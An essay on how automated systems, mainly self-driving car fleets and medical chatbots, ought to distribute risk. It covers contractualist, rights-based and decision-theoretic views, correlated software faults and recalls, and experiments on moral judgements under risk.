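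Teresa might say that a guardian who cared only about Adam would have asked for the second medicine, and so would Bill's guardian. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians agree only because they do not know the outcome. If they did, one of them would object. A guardian's role is to represent what is good for the child, and a better-informed guardian would do this better.

The argument applies directly to the vaccine with the lost records. Whichever 1,000 children turn out to have the gene, a contractualist who knew their names would choose vaccine 1, so he should choose it even without knowing them. But with vaccine 2 there is a minute probability that nobody dies, in which case it would have been the better choice, so strictly speaking the principle doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't settle the choice between policies A and C either, because A might kill nobody.

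Defenders of ex ante Pareto can also appeal to Diamond's idea that a fair chance matters in itself. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by counting each child's chances as part of the outcome, as Broome would. Teresa must then ask whether it is better for both children to be moderately impaired than for one to be healthy and the other severely impaired after both had a fair chance. The answer may depend on how much a fair chance matters.

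Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve relate the problem to a decision about breast cancer screening. In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who were among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor acting on a woman's behalf should not recommend a test that is bad for her in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty to the women who will end up worst off, and might have reason to move resources from other services to make the test less burdensome. A company that offers medical advice through a chatbot may have both roles, since it advises each user and sets a policy for all of them.

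### Do contractualists end up adding after all?

Fried thinks neither version gives contractualists what they want. If we judge risks ex post, anyone an activity kills or badly injures could veto it. Almost every activity will harm someone that badly, so nobody could build a skyscraper or drive a car. The philosopher John Broome called this "moral gridlock". If we judge risks ex ante, most people would accept whichever option gives them the best prospects. When everyone faces roughly the same risks and benefits, that will be roughly the option with the greatest total benefit.

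She finds that most contractualists switch between the two. They give a complaint its full weight if harm to a known person is certain, and discount it otherwise. Frances Kamm, for instance, thinks a town may let its ambulance speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she does not think the town may build or instruct the ambulance so that it won't brake for a pedestrian when braking would kill the five patients inside. By then, taking the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest.

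Fried objects that this makes a principle depend on when we happen to ask for agreement. The objection is especially relevant to self-driving cars, because programmers decide how a car will act once it has detected a potential victim before anyone knows who that victim will be. She also argues that no real act is certain to do harm, since even a gun can misfire. If contractualists reserve their principles for certain harm, they leave nearly all real decisions to those who add up harms and benefits across people, and their verdicts on trolley cases become "a luxury concession".

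The clearest exception, which Fried accepts, is a risk that falls unequally. Suppose a town wants to put a toxic waste dump next to a poor community, where it will reduce property values least. The residents would bear most of the risk and receive few of the benefits, so she thinks it may be right to give them a veto. But if every disadvantaged group could veto every project, the gridlock would return. If the residents had extra votes instead, someone would have to decide how many. Scanlon himself would not let people who live under a flight path stop air travel, because that would be "too confining".

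Fried's charge therefore does not show that ex ante contractualism is the same as adding up. The two views disagree about policies A and C because the risks of C fall on one person. Fried expects such cases to be uncommon, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that routine risky activities, unlike Frick's vaccination case, don't give everyone the same gamble. A car that moves away from a truck and towards a small car distributes risk unequally every time. Contractualists have something distinctive to say about these decisions, as long as they also say how many additional deaths are acceptable for a fairer distribution. Scanlon has since moved towards the ex ante view and has credited Frick's work.

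### Rights against risk

Other philosophers start from rights. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 percent risk of dying. If they release the gas outside, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him in and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson nevertheless thinks a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman in, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

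But the neighbours also have a right not to be killed. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. If every risk violates a right, ordinary activities such as driving through a town are forbidden, because they increase other people's risk of death. A self-driving car that ignored probabilities could also become more dangerous. Goodall describes a proposed system that must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1 percent chance of avoiding another vehicle when it could have braked and had a minor collision.

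An obvious solution is to set a threshold, so that people have a right against risks above 1 in a million, for example, but not against smaller ones. Nozick objected that a minimum probability would be arbitrary, because the rights tradition sets no minimum size for a harm and counts even stealing a penny as a violation of the owner's rights. Hansson replies that a small chance of a great harm need not be treated like a small harm, but he agrees that the theory of rights provides no way to choose the threshold.

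Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a further objection in 2006. Suppose a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. You may do so if he is a murderer but not if he is innocent. You are unsure which he is, and your threshold lets you shoot if the probability that he is innocent is below 5 percent. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different mountains, each with an independent 4 percent probability of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but you may not shoot both, because the probability of killing at least one innocent person would then be about 8 percent.

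A defender of thresholds can answer that rights belong to individuals. Neither skier faces more than a 4 percent risk of being shot while innocent, and no one bears the combined risk. This answer works for separate people but not for repeated risks to the same person. If a van has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a cyclist each time it overtakes her, each pass is well below a limit of 1 in a million, but eleven passes together exceed it. To account for the combined risk, we would have to apply the limit to a longer period or a whole series of acts, and whether the risk is permissible would then depend on which period or series we chose.

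One can also accept that every risk infringes a right but deny that every risk is therefore wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished between infringing a right, which can be justified, and violating it, which cannot. In the 1990s, David McCarthy defended a right against risk and argued that people can be liable for the risks they impose as well as the harm they cause. Under policy A, a small payment to every inhabitant might be enough compensation, while no amount of money would help the person who dies under policy C. But a driver could hardly pay everyone she passes, and being willing to pay does not show that imposing the risk was justified. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to determine which risks are compatible with people's rights have remained "philosophical sketches".

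### Hansson's fair system of risks

Requiring consent does not solve the problem either. Hansson observes that if everyone had to agree, any one person could stop others from driving through town or heating their houses with coal. He would keep the right against risk but allow a society to override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

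Driving can meet Hansson's condition. You and I endanger each other when we drive, but we are both better off than if neither of us could. A polluting factory may fail it. If the whole country shares the profits but only the neighbours breathe the fumes, a large total benefit is not enough to justify the risk to them. Hansson's proposal differs from ex ante contractualism because the advantage can come from the system as a whole, so a single act may be acceptable even if it is bad for the person it endangers.

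Much depends on what counts as the system and what we compare it with. Fried raises the same question about attempts to balance a person's risks over a lifetime, because it isn't clear which activities to include or over what period. Nearly everyone is better off with motor traffic than without it, so by that standard almost any way of programming a car would benefit them. But if we compare each setting with the available alternative that is best for each person, someone will be worse off under every setting. The condition that the system be equitable has to exclude settings that benefit everyone a little but some people far more than others.

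A company with millions of users would have to weigh the risks and benefits separately for each group it affects. Risks to users are easier to justify because users receive the service. But cyclists overtaken by self-driving vans may never order a delivery, and patients who wait longer because a chatbot sends more people to hospital may never have used one. If they don't use the product, they would have to benefit in another way, for example because the vans are safer than the human drivers they replace.

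The company would also have to justify how it distributes risk among the people who do benefit. Krügel suggests that a car could give cyclists extra protection because they impose less risk on others. Drivers could accept this as part of a reciprocal system, even though it slightly increases their own risk. It would be harder to justify a setting that moves risk from truck drivers to small-car drivers only because this lowers the total risk, since small-car drivers are already more vulnerable and get nothing in return.

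A company can't claim that its system works to everyone's advantage if it can't tell whom the system harms. Hansson estimates that epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a risk only if the risk rises by about 10 percent or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an increase of up to one percentage point may go unnoticed. Among a million users, that would be as many as 10,000 extra deaths, while the limits usually proposed for an acceptable risk of death, between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, would allow one to ten. More data would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not remove other differences between users and non-users. The company would therefore need to compare similar groups from the start and include people outside its user base.

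## Should risks be judged case by case or across all copies of a system?

A driver who has to decide whether to change lanes makes one decision, while a company that writes the software for a self-driving car settles how every copy will behave whenever the same situation comes up. Thoma assumes that today's artificial agents can't bear moral responsibility themselves, so they act as proxies for people. What she calls the moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear for whom they act. A car may be deciding on behalf of its user, who faces a single choice, or on behalf of its designer or a regulator, who settles thousands of choices at once.

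Crowd-sourced dilemmas presuppose that risks should be judged case by case. In an essay about the Moral Machine, Thoma objects that its respondents consider one car in one accident, which is the question a human driver would have faced. The programmer has to decide how thousands of cars should handle accidents of this kind. A survey with realistic probabilities would have the same problem if respondents considered one car at a time. The programmer's question is fairly new, because traffic laws never controlled human drivers closely enough for anyone to settle all their emergency decisions in advance.

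Whether a car should swerve can depend on whether the choice is judged for that car alone or for every car in the same position. In Thoma's examples, the cars don't affect one another, and the two perspectives conflict only because the outcomes are uncertain. She grants that cars can affect one another, for instance when a coordinated driving style prevents traffic jams. But every user would benefit from a common rule there, so users and regulators could agree on it.

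### From one choice to thousands

Thoma thinks a rescue centre may reasonably save one person for certain instead of taking a 50 percent chance of saving three. She then supposes that someone must make 100 independent choices of this kind at once, using the same rule for all of them. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is only about 0.04 percent, because that would require 33 or fewer successes.

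Thoma considers 100,000 repetitions of the lane change. Under the "safe" rule, the cars always stay in their lane, which rules out killing two people at once, and 300 people die on average. Under the "risky" rule, they always change lanes, and the average is 200. Thoma puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths under the "safe" rule below 0.1 percent, but a Poisson calculation, the usual method for counting rare independent events, gives about 0.14 percent. For more than 250 deaths under the "risky" rule, it gives 0.7 percent, which matches her figure. The small correction doesn't affect her conclusion that insisting on the "safe" rule for the whole fleet would be unreasonably cautious.

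The number of repetitions matters, however.

| Number of choices | Average result of the "safe" rule | Average result of the "risky" rule | Chance that the "risky" rule does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rescue | 1 saved | 1.5 saved | 50% |
| 10 rescues | 10 saved | 15 saved | 17% |
| 100 rescues | 100 saved | 150 saved | 0.04% |
| 1,000 lane changes | 3 deaths | 2 deaths | 27% |
| 10,000 lane changes | 30 deaths | 20 deaths | 11% |
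| 100,000 lane changes | 300 deaths | 200 deaths | 0.01% |

A small company whose cars face this situation 1,000 times can't be nearly certain of the better result. It can still point to the lower average, but that argument also applies to a single lane change.

### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson described a similar pattern in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. He would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, the same condition under which the risky rescue rule does worse. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* gives the probability of this as 1 in 2,300.

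Samuelson called his colleague's reasoning a fallacy. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. Stefánsson reconstructs the argument by working backwards. After 99 tosses, the colleague would refuse the 100th, whatever he had won or lost. That makes the 99th toss the last one he might accept, so he would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

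Whether this applies to a fleet of cars depends on how bad each further death is. Karl, who counts *n* deaths as a harm of *n*², wants a single car to stay in its lane. But if one person has already died, staying adds an expected harm of 0.003 × (4 − 1) = 0.009 and changing lanes adds 0.001 × (9 − 1) = 0.008. Karl then prefers changing lanes, so he doesn't meet Samuelson's condition. Over 100,000 lane-change decisions, his expected harm is about 90,300 if the cars stay and 40,400 if they change. He would switch to the "risky" rule at about 200 decisions, far more than any one driver is likely to face.

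To meet Samuelson's condition and always prefer staying, someone would have to consider each further death more than twice as bad as the one before. If the factor were three, she would agree with Karl about the single lane change, but for her the twentieth death would be over a billion times as bad as the first. Someone can therefore be cautious in one case and bold across a fleet without violating expected utility theory. Ross (1999) likewise finds in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of favourable bets can be consistent with the theory.

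People who weigh probabilities as Buchak allows can also refuse one bet but accept a hundred, for a different reason. Samuelson assumes that if you would refuse the last bet whatever the results of the first 99, you must also refuse it before you know those results. Stefánsson thinks anyone who considers risk aversion rational has good reason to reject this principle, because the last bet does pay off if the coin lands the right way. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the certain option is better in a single rescue, but a hundred risky rescues together are worth about 141.5 lives, compared with 100 for the certain options. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that Buchak's theory makes nearly the same recommendations as expected utility theory if people evaluate long series of choices as a whole.

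Samuelson also warned that an insurer doesn't become safer just by insuring more ships, since that increases what it can lose. Similarly, when a fleet goes from 1,000 to 100,000 lane changes under the "risky" rule, the standard deviation of the number of deaths rises from 2 to 20, although it falls relative to the average. Each owner does become safer when more owners share the same ships, and a company can divide a financial loss among its shareholders in the same way, but deaths can't be divided like this.

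### The case for each perspective

Thoma's first argument for the user's perspective is liberal neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, and she finds it plausible that governments and technology companies shouldn't impose one view on all of them. For this reason, some philosophers want owners to choose their car's ethical settings. In a talk, Thoma adds that such settings should then include one for risk aversion, which these philosophers usually leave out.

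Her second argument is that if the law holds users responsible for what their cars do, it seems unfair to program the cars in a way that makes sense only for a whole fleet. Users are also closer to the harm, because they decide to use the car and may witness the accident and have to live with the memory. They may therefore feel responsible even if the law blames the manufacturer.

The argument from neutrality is weak in the lane-change case. The passenger is safe either way, and neither the pedestrian nor the people in the other car agreed to her settings. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes AI agents that represent a user from AI agents that are tools for getting good results. An assistant that answers emails in someone's name should take about as many risks as that person would. But the researchers would not let a reckless driver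 pass on her habits to a self-driving car, and many of the people a car endangers are outside it.

Buchak argues that a company acting for its users without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule protects people from losses but ignores the gains they miss, which can matter just as much. In the lane-change case, a fleet that follows the rule also kills more people in total, because it is cautious about killing two people at once.

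The main argument for the designer's perspective is that designers control all these choices. To program cars as cautious proxies for individual users, they would have to disregard about 100 additional deaths they can foresee. Thoma also mentions an argument from luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two people may use identical cars in the same way, but only one meets a stumbling pedestrian. It seems unfair to hold only that person responsible, which is a reason to place responsibility with a larger group or the company.

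This perspective also has drawbacks. The cars will sometimes do things a thoughtful driver would have rejected, and their users have to accept this. Companies or governments also gain control over decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies could make these decisions with little democratic oversight.

Thoma doesn't say which perspective is right, and thinks the answer may vary with the context. She rejects the compromise of treating a car as a proxy for both users and designers. The two could negotiate a rule, but they would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one lane change or 100,000. For risks to strangers, the designer's perspective seems stronger, because the user has no special claim to decide how much danger other people face. But the designer can be nearly certain of a better total only if the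 outcomes are independent, as Thoma assumes.

### When every copy has the same fault

Copies of one program share its mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the lane-change software has a hidden fault, which raises the probability of a fatal crash from 0.1 to 2 percent each time. As before, every such crash kills two people. The average number of deaths over 100,000 lane changes is then

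0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 4,000 = 238.

This is still below 300, so a company that minimises expected deaths will have its cars change lanes. But the company now accepts a 1 percent chance of about 4,000 deaths. More lane changes won't reduce this chance, whereas with independent crashes the chance of doing worse than the "safe" rule shrinks towards zero.

Risk attitudes matter again for the whole fleet. Karl's expected harm from changing lanes rises from 40,400 to about 200,000, more than twice the harm of staying, so he returns to the "safe" rule. With Buchak's weights and *r*(*p*) = *p*², changing lanes is as bad as 287 certain deaths and staying is as bad as 310, so the cars should still change. With the somewhat more cautious *r*(*p*) = *p*³, the figures are 329 and 315, so the cars should stay.

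For a single user, the fault raises the chance of a fatal crash only from 0.1 to 0.119 percent. But the designer, who was risk-neutral in Thoma's original case, now has a particular reason for caution. The example assumes that no shared fault affects staying in the lane. If the same fault also made the car worse at noticing pedestrians, staying would become more dangerous too.

Recent recalls show that shared faults are a practical problem. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis whose software failed to recognise some closed construction zones on freeways. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the US regulator said that all of them had the fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, one about closed freeway lanes and one about police hand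 signals, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo counted eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. A shared fault therefore makes every car more likely to fail in the same kind of situation, without making them all fail at once.

A company can also correct all copies together, unlike human drivers. In the example, the faulty software would cause a fatal crash about once in every 50 lane changes. If the company noticed after ten crashes and withdrew the feature, 20 people would have died instead of 4,000. But corrections can fail, as when Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes and three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones a few days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The larger danger is a fault whose effects appear slowly,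 such as bad medical advice that harms people only after they have followed it for years.

Faults can extend beyond one company's products. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, cites an argument by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that errors become perfectly correlated when several institutions use the same model. If a chatbot gave one hospital a wrong answer about a patient, it would probably give the same wrong answer to a second hospital that described the same patient. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the same work for the point that a shared model can look best to each institution and still be worse for society than a variety of less accurate judges.

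Buying from different suppliers may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. To judge how bad a shared error could be, a regulator may therefore have to look at several companies' systems together.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far the company could quantify everything, including the chance of a hidden fault, but with new software it often can't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how people react to unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they consider red more likely than black, and the second suggests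 the opposite, so no single set of probabilities explains both.

Both preferred bets have known chances of winning, 30 out of 90 and 60 out of 90. Decision theorists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. A standard objection is that yellow wins in both options of the second choice and so shouldn't affect it. Defenders reply that a cautious person can reasonably give weight to how little she knows. Ellsberg reported that many people kept to their choices after thinking them over.

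Suppose engineers know only that the probability of a fatal crash when changing lanes is between 0.05 and 0.2 percent. Over 100,000 lane changes, the average number of deaths is then between 100 and 400, compared with 300 for staying. If the company treats every value in the range as equally likely, it expects 250 deaths and lets the cars change lanes. If it is ambiguity-averse, it may prefer the known 300. Repeating the lane change many times doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the unknown probability is the same for every copy, just as a shared fault is.

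Maximin selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. The worst outcome of staying in the lane is one death and the worst outcome of changing is two, so maximin keeps the car in its lane. Samuelson observed that someone who follows a rule like this would refuse his bet no matter how many times it was repeated, because a losing streak always remains possible. Likewise, maximin would keep every car in its lane even if the chance of the worse crash were one in a billion.

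Harsanyi made this objection in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who is offered a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin, she should take the dull job because the plane to Chicago might crash. John Rawls, the rule's best-known defender, thought it suitable only when probabilities are unreliable, the cautious option guarantees a satisfactory result, and the alternatives could have intolerable results. The lane-change case doesn't meet these conditions, because the cautious option also kills people.

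A milder version applies the rule to the averages. The company stays because the worst average is 300 deaths for staying and 400 for changing. This makes some use of the evidence, but the result depends on the top of the range. Suppose the top were 0.14 percent, so that the highest average for changing was 280 deaths and the company chose to change. If one pessimistic engineer raised the top to 0.16 percent, that average would rise to 320 and the company would stay, even though the new figure may be very unlikely.

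Precautionary principles are similar in spirit. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is fairly modest, but a stronger version would forbid a new technology until its makers have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping self-driving cars off the road leaves people at risk from human drivers. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

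Defenders of precaution can answer that it is meant for severe harms that are hard to reverse, and that it often means going slowly while collecting evidence. In the lane-change example, collecting that evidence would be difficult. In a trial of 2,000 lane changes, a company would expect one fatal crash if the risk were at the bottom of its estimated range and four if it were at the top. That is too few crashes to distinguish the two risks reliably, and the trial could already kill several people. The company would have to learn from near misses and simulations instead.

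As a precaution, Waymo took its cars off freeways until it could be confident about closed lanes. Some freeway trips presumably moved to city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists, so even this decision shifted risk from some people to others.

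## Do people judge differently when harm is a risk and not a certainty?

Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known facts. Experiments can test whether ordinary people also use different standards when an outcome is uncertain. If they do, their answers to forced-choice dilemmas will be a poor guide to where they want a car to drive within its lane.

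### Giving the five a chance to escape

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, ran three online studies with 1,011 US residents, each of whom judged one dilemma. The first study, as Krügel describes it, began with the standard trolley case, and 92 percent of the participants who read this version wanted to divert the trolley from the five people to the one. Others read that the five had a 1 percent chance of getting out of the way in time, and 91 percent of them wanted to divert it.

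The second study raised the five people's chance of escape to 20, 50 and 80 percent, and support for diverting the trolley fell gradually. At 80 percent, when the five faced only a 20 percent risk of death, 49 percent of participants still wanted to sacrifice the one.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a point where the lane narrowed and had to endanger either five road workers or a single worker. The probability of an accident was always 1 percent for the single worker and was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 percent for the five. When both sides had the same risk, 90 percent of participants chose to endanger the single worker. Support for this choice dropped as the risk to the five decreased, as it had with the trolley.

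Someone who cares only about avoiding collisions would let the trolley continue if the five had any chance of escape, because a 99 percent probability of an accident is lower than 100 percent. Only 9 percent of participants let it continue, about as many as when the five had no chance. Most people evidently considered how many would die as well as how likely an accident was.

The even split at a 20 percent risk is roughly what we would expect from people who count expected deaths. Since 5 × 0.2 = 1, both options lead to one expected death, and Ruth, who considers two deaths twice as bad as one, would be indifferent. More generally, if the five face a risk *p*, someone whose scale of harm is *f* wants to divert the trolley whenever

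*p* · *f*(5) > *f*(1), or *f*(5) / *f*(1) > 1/*p*.

When the risk to the five was 20 percent, about half the participants chose as if five deaths were more than five times as bad as one, and the other half as if they were less than five times as bad. Karl considers five deaths 25 times as bad as one, so he would sacrifice the single person as long as the risk to the five was above 4 percent. The typical participant's choices were closer to Ruth's than to Karl's.

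The split is a rough estimate. The three studies had ten versions, so if Krügel and Uhl divided their participants evenly, about 100 people answered each. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie between 39 and 59 percent. Participants may also have split evenly because some wanted to protect the larger group whatever the odds, while others wanted to protect the one person who faced certain death, as Frick's theory recommends. If everyone had counted expected deaths without error, support for diverting the trolley would have stayed near 92 percent until the risk to the five fell to 20 percent. Support began to fall earlier, so either people weigh deaths differently from one another or their answers become less consistent as the options become more alike.

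The third study is informative because it divides every probability in the second by 100. Under the independence condition of expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's choice, but in gambles for money it often does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

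Buchak's theory allows for this kind of caution. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 20 percent risk of five deaths is as bad as 5 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.8 certain deaths, so a cautious person would clearly prefer to divert the trolley. At the small risks in the road worker case, the same person would be almost indifferent, because the two options are as bad as 0.01998 and 0.0199 certain deaths. If many participants had thought this way, support for endangering the single person should have been noticeably higher in the trolley case, but Krügel describes the answers as virtually identical. The trolley was already heading for the five, whereas the car had to be steered to one side or the other, and this difference could have masked an effect of the probabilities. Still, the result gives some support to using questions about large risks to learn how people judge small ones.

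### Placing a car between two others

Participants in these studies had only two options, but Krügel and Uhl (2024) gave people 99. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a yellow self-driving car between two other vehicles, and asked them to move it to where they thought it should drive. The closer the car was to another vehicle, the more likely it was to hit that vehicle. Red bars below the other vehicles showed these two probabilities, and the overall probability of a crash was lowest when the car was exactly in the middle. Krügel and Uhl told participants that a crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved.

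Each participant saw one of 29 situations. These differed in how many people were in the other vehicles, whether the vehicle on the right was a car or a bicycle, and whether participants had to imagine riding in the yellow car. The yellow car started from a random position, so no answer counted as leaving things as they were.

With one person in each of the other cars, participants placed the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. If one of the cars was fuller, they moved the yellow car away from it by about two steps for each additional passenger. They gave a car with five people about nine steps more room than a car with one. Leaving the middle makes a crash more likely overall, so participants accepted a higher probability of a crash in return for a less severe one.

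Whether they gave each death its full weight is harder to determine. Suppose the probability of hitting a car falls by a fixed percentage with every step away from it, so that *x* steps multiply it by e^(−*ax*). With five people in one car and one in the other, someone who minimises expected deaths will move *x* steps from the middle, to the point where

5 · e^(−*ax*) = e^(*ax*), which gives *x* = ln 5 / (2*a*).

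The best position is about 8 steps from the middle if the probability falls by 10 percent with each step, and about 16 steps if it falls by 5 percent. The participants saw bars rather than numbers, so their nine steps could mean either that they counted deaths fully or that they gave the larger group too little weight.

People who imagined themselves in the yellow car placed it in much the same way, even though the middle would have been safest for them. They moved it about 1.6 steps per additional passenger, and the difference from the empty car was well within the range of chance. Krügel and Uhl also compared situations in which the total number of deaths would be the same with and without a rider, and again found no difference. To check that participants had understood the task, the researchers invited some back and asked where their own risk would be lowest, and 99 of the 108 correctly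 chose the middle.

Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the 2016 surveys on the "social dilemma", in which people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but did not want to ride in one. They suggest that people are more altruistic when they risk death than when they are certain to die. Someone might run into a burning building to save a child if the rescuer has a chance of getting out, but not if the rescuer is sure to die.

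This is plausible, but the reluctance in 2016 concerned what people would buy, not what they considered moral. Krügel and Uhl asked the German participants where the car should drive, not whether they would buy a car that drove there. The answers may therefore agree with the 2016 moral judgements rather than contradict the stated buying plans. Krügel and Uhl recognise that participants may not have identified with the rider, and propose a follow-up in which people lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

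Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, though the difference could have been due to chance. The cyclist's greater vulnerability can't explain it, because every crash in the study was fatal. That assumption also limits how far the results apply to ordinary traffic, where many collisions cause only injuries or damage. A participant who would keep away from the fuller car when a crash would kill everyone in it might choose differently between one death and several broken legs.

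*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended this research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In each country, the vast majority balanced probability against severity instead of following the rule of minimising accidents, and the balance hardly differed between countries. In every country, the social dilemma disappeared and cyclists received no bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify.

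Krügel and Uhl conclude that it will be easier to reach a global consensus about risks than about crashes. But their results differ less from the Moral Machine's than this suggests. Moral Machine respondents also agreed on saving more people, and the clusters of countries differed most clearly over age and pets. The agreement Krügel and Uhl found concerns the probability and severity of accidents, so it may be due as much to the choice of topic as to the introduction of risk. The disagreements over age might reappear if researchers asked how much extra risk an elderly pedestrian should bear to protect a child.

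### Defaults, hindsight and known victims

Other experiments have found preferences that a count of expected deaths does not explain. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) report two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, a self-driving car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either could lead to a collision with another road user. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the probabilities when these were known, and varied less when they were unknown. People seemed to regard staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss.

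This is compatible with Krügel and Uhl's results, because a default can influence an answer only if one option counts as carrying on as before. The slider had no such option, and apparently neither did the road worker case. Respondents to the Moral Machine slightly favoured cars that kept to their course even when every outcome was certain, so the preference is not peculiar to risk, though it may matter more when people have no probabilities to guide them. Some participants may also have doubted the figures they read and assumed, as Davnall argues, that braking in a straight line is safer.

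In their second experiment, Meder and colleagues asked participants to evaluate a car that had already hit someone. Knowing the bad result affected people's opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in the lane. A company whose cars swerve whenever this lowers expected deaths may therefore receive more blame for the crashes that remain, even if there are fewer of them. Dilemmas whose outcomes are certain can't reveal this effect, because respondents already know the result when they judge the choice.

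People also care about what a car does after a crash. Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe gave 1,138 US residents a choice between two risky courses of action. In some versions, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after a collision on one course but not on the other. The victims would die regardless, but the car's later behaviour had a substantial effect on which course participants chose. Someone who judged the options only by the possible deaths and their probabilities would have ignored this behaviour.

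Whether the victims are already determined can matter too, at least when people give money. In 2003, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported an experiment in which some participants lost their money and others could share theirs with one of the losers. People gave more if they had already drawn the recipient's number than if they were about to draw it, although they learned nothing else about the person. Appeals for a housing charity also raised more when the charity had already chosen the family that would benefit. The effect of identifying victims is probably modest, since a 2016 review of many such studies by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that it was small on average.

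These findings fit the claim that societies care more about a trapped miner than about a statistical victim, but they are about giving money to a stranger, not putting one in danger. Krügel and Uhl's experiments don't test whether the same preference holds when people endanger others. Their participants saw or read about particular people in particular places, such as the single worker at the side of the road. No participant had to compare that worker's death with a tiny risk to each of a million people, as the city does when it chooses between policies A and C.

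### Imagined and real choices

The answers in all the studies of cars and trolleys so far were hypothetical. Researchers can't let anyone die to find out what people would really do, so they use smaller harms.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students at Ghent University into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The students heard that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do. This second group was twice as likely to choose to spare the single mouse as the students who saw the cages. Bostyn and colleagues also reported that the first group's answers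 to ten hypothetical dilemmas, given one to two weeks earlier, did not predict who pressed the button.

Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data from both groups together and reached a different conclusion. Students who had favoured sacrificing a few to save more in the hypothetical dilemmas were more willing to shock the single mouse, and there was no significant evidence that this connection depended on whether the mice were real. They did confirm that students were more willing to press the button when the choice was real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) replied that their own conclusion had rested on three findings, and that the dilemmas' failure to predict behaviour was only one of them.

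Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) replaced the mice with people in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. Their 794 participants met three people with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a real, painful shock. A participant could spare the two by walking up to the third and pressing a button on that person's shoulder. According to the study's summary, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

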